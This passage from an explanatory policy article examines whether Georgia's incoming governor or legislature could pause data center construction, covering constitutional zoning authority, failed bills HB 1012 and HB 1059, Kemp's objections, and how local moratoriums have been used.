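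One speech is not enough to conclude that she has dropped the pause, but the measures she mentioned in it are easier to carry out. A governor has the best chance of pausing incentives that state agencies can grant or refuse. The sales tax exemption is set by statute, so it makes more sense to ask for a repeal than to rely on an order. Neither measure would stop construction, although either could lead a company to build elsewhere.

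### Why the governor probably can't do it alone

In most states, cities and counties get their zoning power from the legislature. In Georgia, Article IX, Section II, Paragraph IV of the constitution has given that power directly to each city and county since 1983. The legislature may pass general laws on the procedures local governments follow, such as the Zoning Procedures Law, and this is the only restriction in the paragraph, according to *An Overview Of Local Government Land Use Regulation*. The paragraph gives the governor no role, so an order telling Cobb County to reject every data center rezoning would be easy to challenge.

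Bluestein and colleagues report that after the election, attorneys at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland also questioned whether Bottoms could impose a statewide moratorium through executive action alone. They thought a temporary or more targeted pause was possible, especially if she could agree with the legislature on protecting resources or electricity customers. Developers who already have approvals and have spent heavily would be another obstacle.

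In one example of a targeted pause, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency in July 2026 to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause is to last while another department studies the effects of data centers, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. This part of the order works through a state permit and doesn't change local zoning, although it is widely called a statewide moratorium.

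Bottoms could try something similar with the Georgia Environmental Protection Division's air and water permits. Because most large data centers have backup generators, a pause on air permits could delay many of them, including by-right projects. Opponents would probably argue that existing law requires the division to process applications. Councils could still rezone land during the pause, just as local approvals continued when the state paused regional reviews in 2025.

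### House Bill 1012

The legislature has a stronger basis for a statewide pause. *House Bill 1012*, introduced in 2026 by Romman, Ridley and colleagues, relied on Article III of the constitution, which lets legislators restrict land use to protect the state's natural resources, environment and "vital areas." The bill called data centers a valuable economic resource but said the state should pause construction until it fully understood their effects.

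The moratorium would have barred cities, counties and local authorities from issuing permits, licenses or certificates for data center construction before March 1, 2027. It would have exempted permits issued before July 1, 2026. Together, these dates would have let local governments keep issuing permits through June, so the pause would have lasted eight months. The exemption would have protected projects already under construction and avoided some of the strongest lawsuits from their owners.

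The bill had other gaps. It covered permits but not rezonings, so councils could apparently have kept rezoning farmland for data centers during the moratorium. It also didn't stop state agencies from issuing permits. Its definition of a data center had no minimum size, so it might have included a small server building at a hospital or university.

Representative Ruwa Romman wanted officials to use the time to study water, energy and the actual revenue from data centers instead of relying on projections, according to Axios' *Georgia emerges as a battleground over AI data centers*. The bill didn't require a study. A second bill, Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 1059*, would have stopped permits for two and a half years, until the end of 2028, and created a 14-member commission to assess data centers.

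Axios' *Data center fight hits Georgia politics* reports that both were among roughly 20 measures that failed to pass that session. As a result, no court has had to decide whether the legislature's power to protect the environment allows it to stop one type of building statewide. Opponents could argue that doing so is zoning, which the constitution leaves to local governments. Supporters could reply that the constitution would have little reason to give legislators power over land use if they could never limit what cities and counties allow.

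Bottoms would need votes from Republicans, who control the state Senate, to pass a similar bill. They may be more willing to repeal the sales tax exemption, since Republican senators pushed for repeal in 2026. A construction pause would be harder for them to support because it would stop projects even where local officials want the investment.

### What about counties that want data centers?

Governor Brian Kemp, who leaves office in January, makes this objection. In June, he said that poor areas of Georgia are begging for data centers to bring jobs (Hallas, 2026, *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center plan is dangerous for Georgia*). He called Bottoms's proposal "insane" and presented data centers as part of a race with China. He also said the state was not trying to force data centers on people who don't want them (Bluestein, 2026, *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s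 data center future*).

Tax revenue is a stronger argument for Kemp's position than jobs are, especially in a city as small as Kingston. If officials and neighbors there both want a data center, a statewide pause meant to give Georgians more say would take that decision away from them. The Georgia Chamber of Commerce is now looking for local leaders who want data centers, an approach that at least starts with places that might agree to them.

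Supporters of a pause answer that a county doesn't bear all the costs of its decision. Georgia Power builds plants and lines for the whole system, so a data center that suits one poor county could raise bills in another. Amy Sharma, who runs the nonprofit Science for Georgia, told Bluestein that people across party and income lines dislike data centers, and that nobody thinks the government is doing enough to protect the public. In an April AJC poll, nearly 53 percent of likely Republican primary voters and more than 75 percent of likely Democratic primary voters disapproved of a data center in their community.

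That poll doesn't show what people in Georgia's poorest counties think. Local leaders who ask for a data center don't necessarily speak for their residents either, as Effingham County showed. Kemp's assurance that nobody is forcing data centers on communities is hard to accept where old zoning allows them by right.

In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro imposed requirements that effectively block new projects facing local opposition but let others proceed. That approach could address some of Kemp's objection. Rick Jackson, the Republican whom Bottoms defeated, opposed a statewide pause but proposed giving local governments the power to reject projects. They already have that power over rezonings, so his plan would have mattered most where zoning already allows data centers by right. Either approach would need a fair way to measure local support, and a council vote after 15 days' notice might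 not be enough.

### Does a pause give residents more say?

A moratorium gives residents time, but no vote, letter or longer hearing. Its benefit depends on what officials do before it ends. Social Circle, east of Atlanta, used its pause to require a special use permit for data centers even in industrial districts, so neighbors there now get a public hearing. Fayetteville went from a pause to a complete ban in about five weeks.

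Coweta County also used its pause to write new rules. The delay gave Project Sail's opponents more time to organize, but it gave the same time to the developer, who could afford lawyers and consultants.

Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a conservation group on the Georgia coast, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that governments must use moratoriums to write strong laws that reflect what residents want. For a local government, that means publishing a draft and holding hearings on it well before the moratorium expires. Otherwise officials may have to choose between adopting rules that few people have read and letting applications resume under the old code.

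A statewide pause would have the same problem. If Georgia stopped data centers for a year and changed nothing else, residents would afterwards have the same 15-day minimum for notice, and by-right projects would still need no hearing.

Legislators could change the notice rules without a moratorium. The constitution expressly allows them to set procedures for local zoning, so they have much clearer authority to require earlier notice, mailed letters or a sign for every special use permit than to halt construction. Republicans who favor local control should find such a law easier to support, because each city and county could still accept or refuse a data center. The law would also apply to every later project, while a one-year moratorium would expire right when many of the delayed applications arrived.
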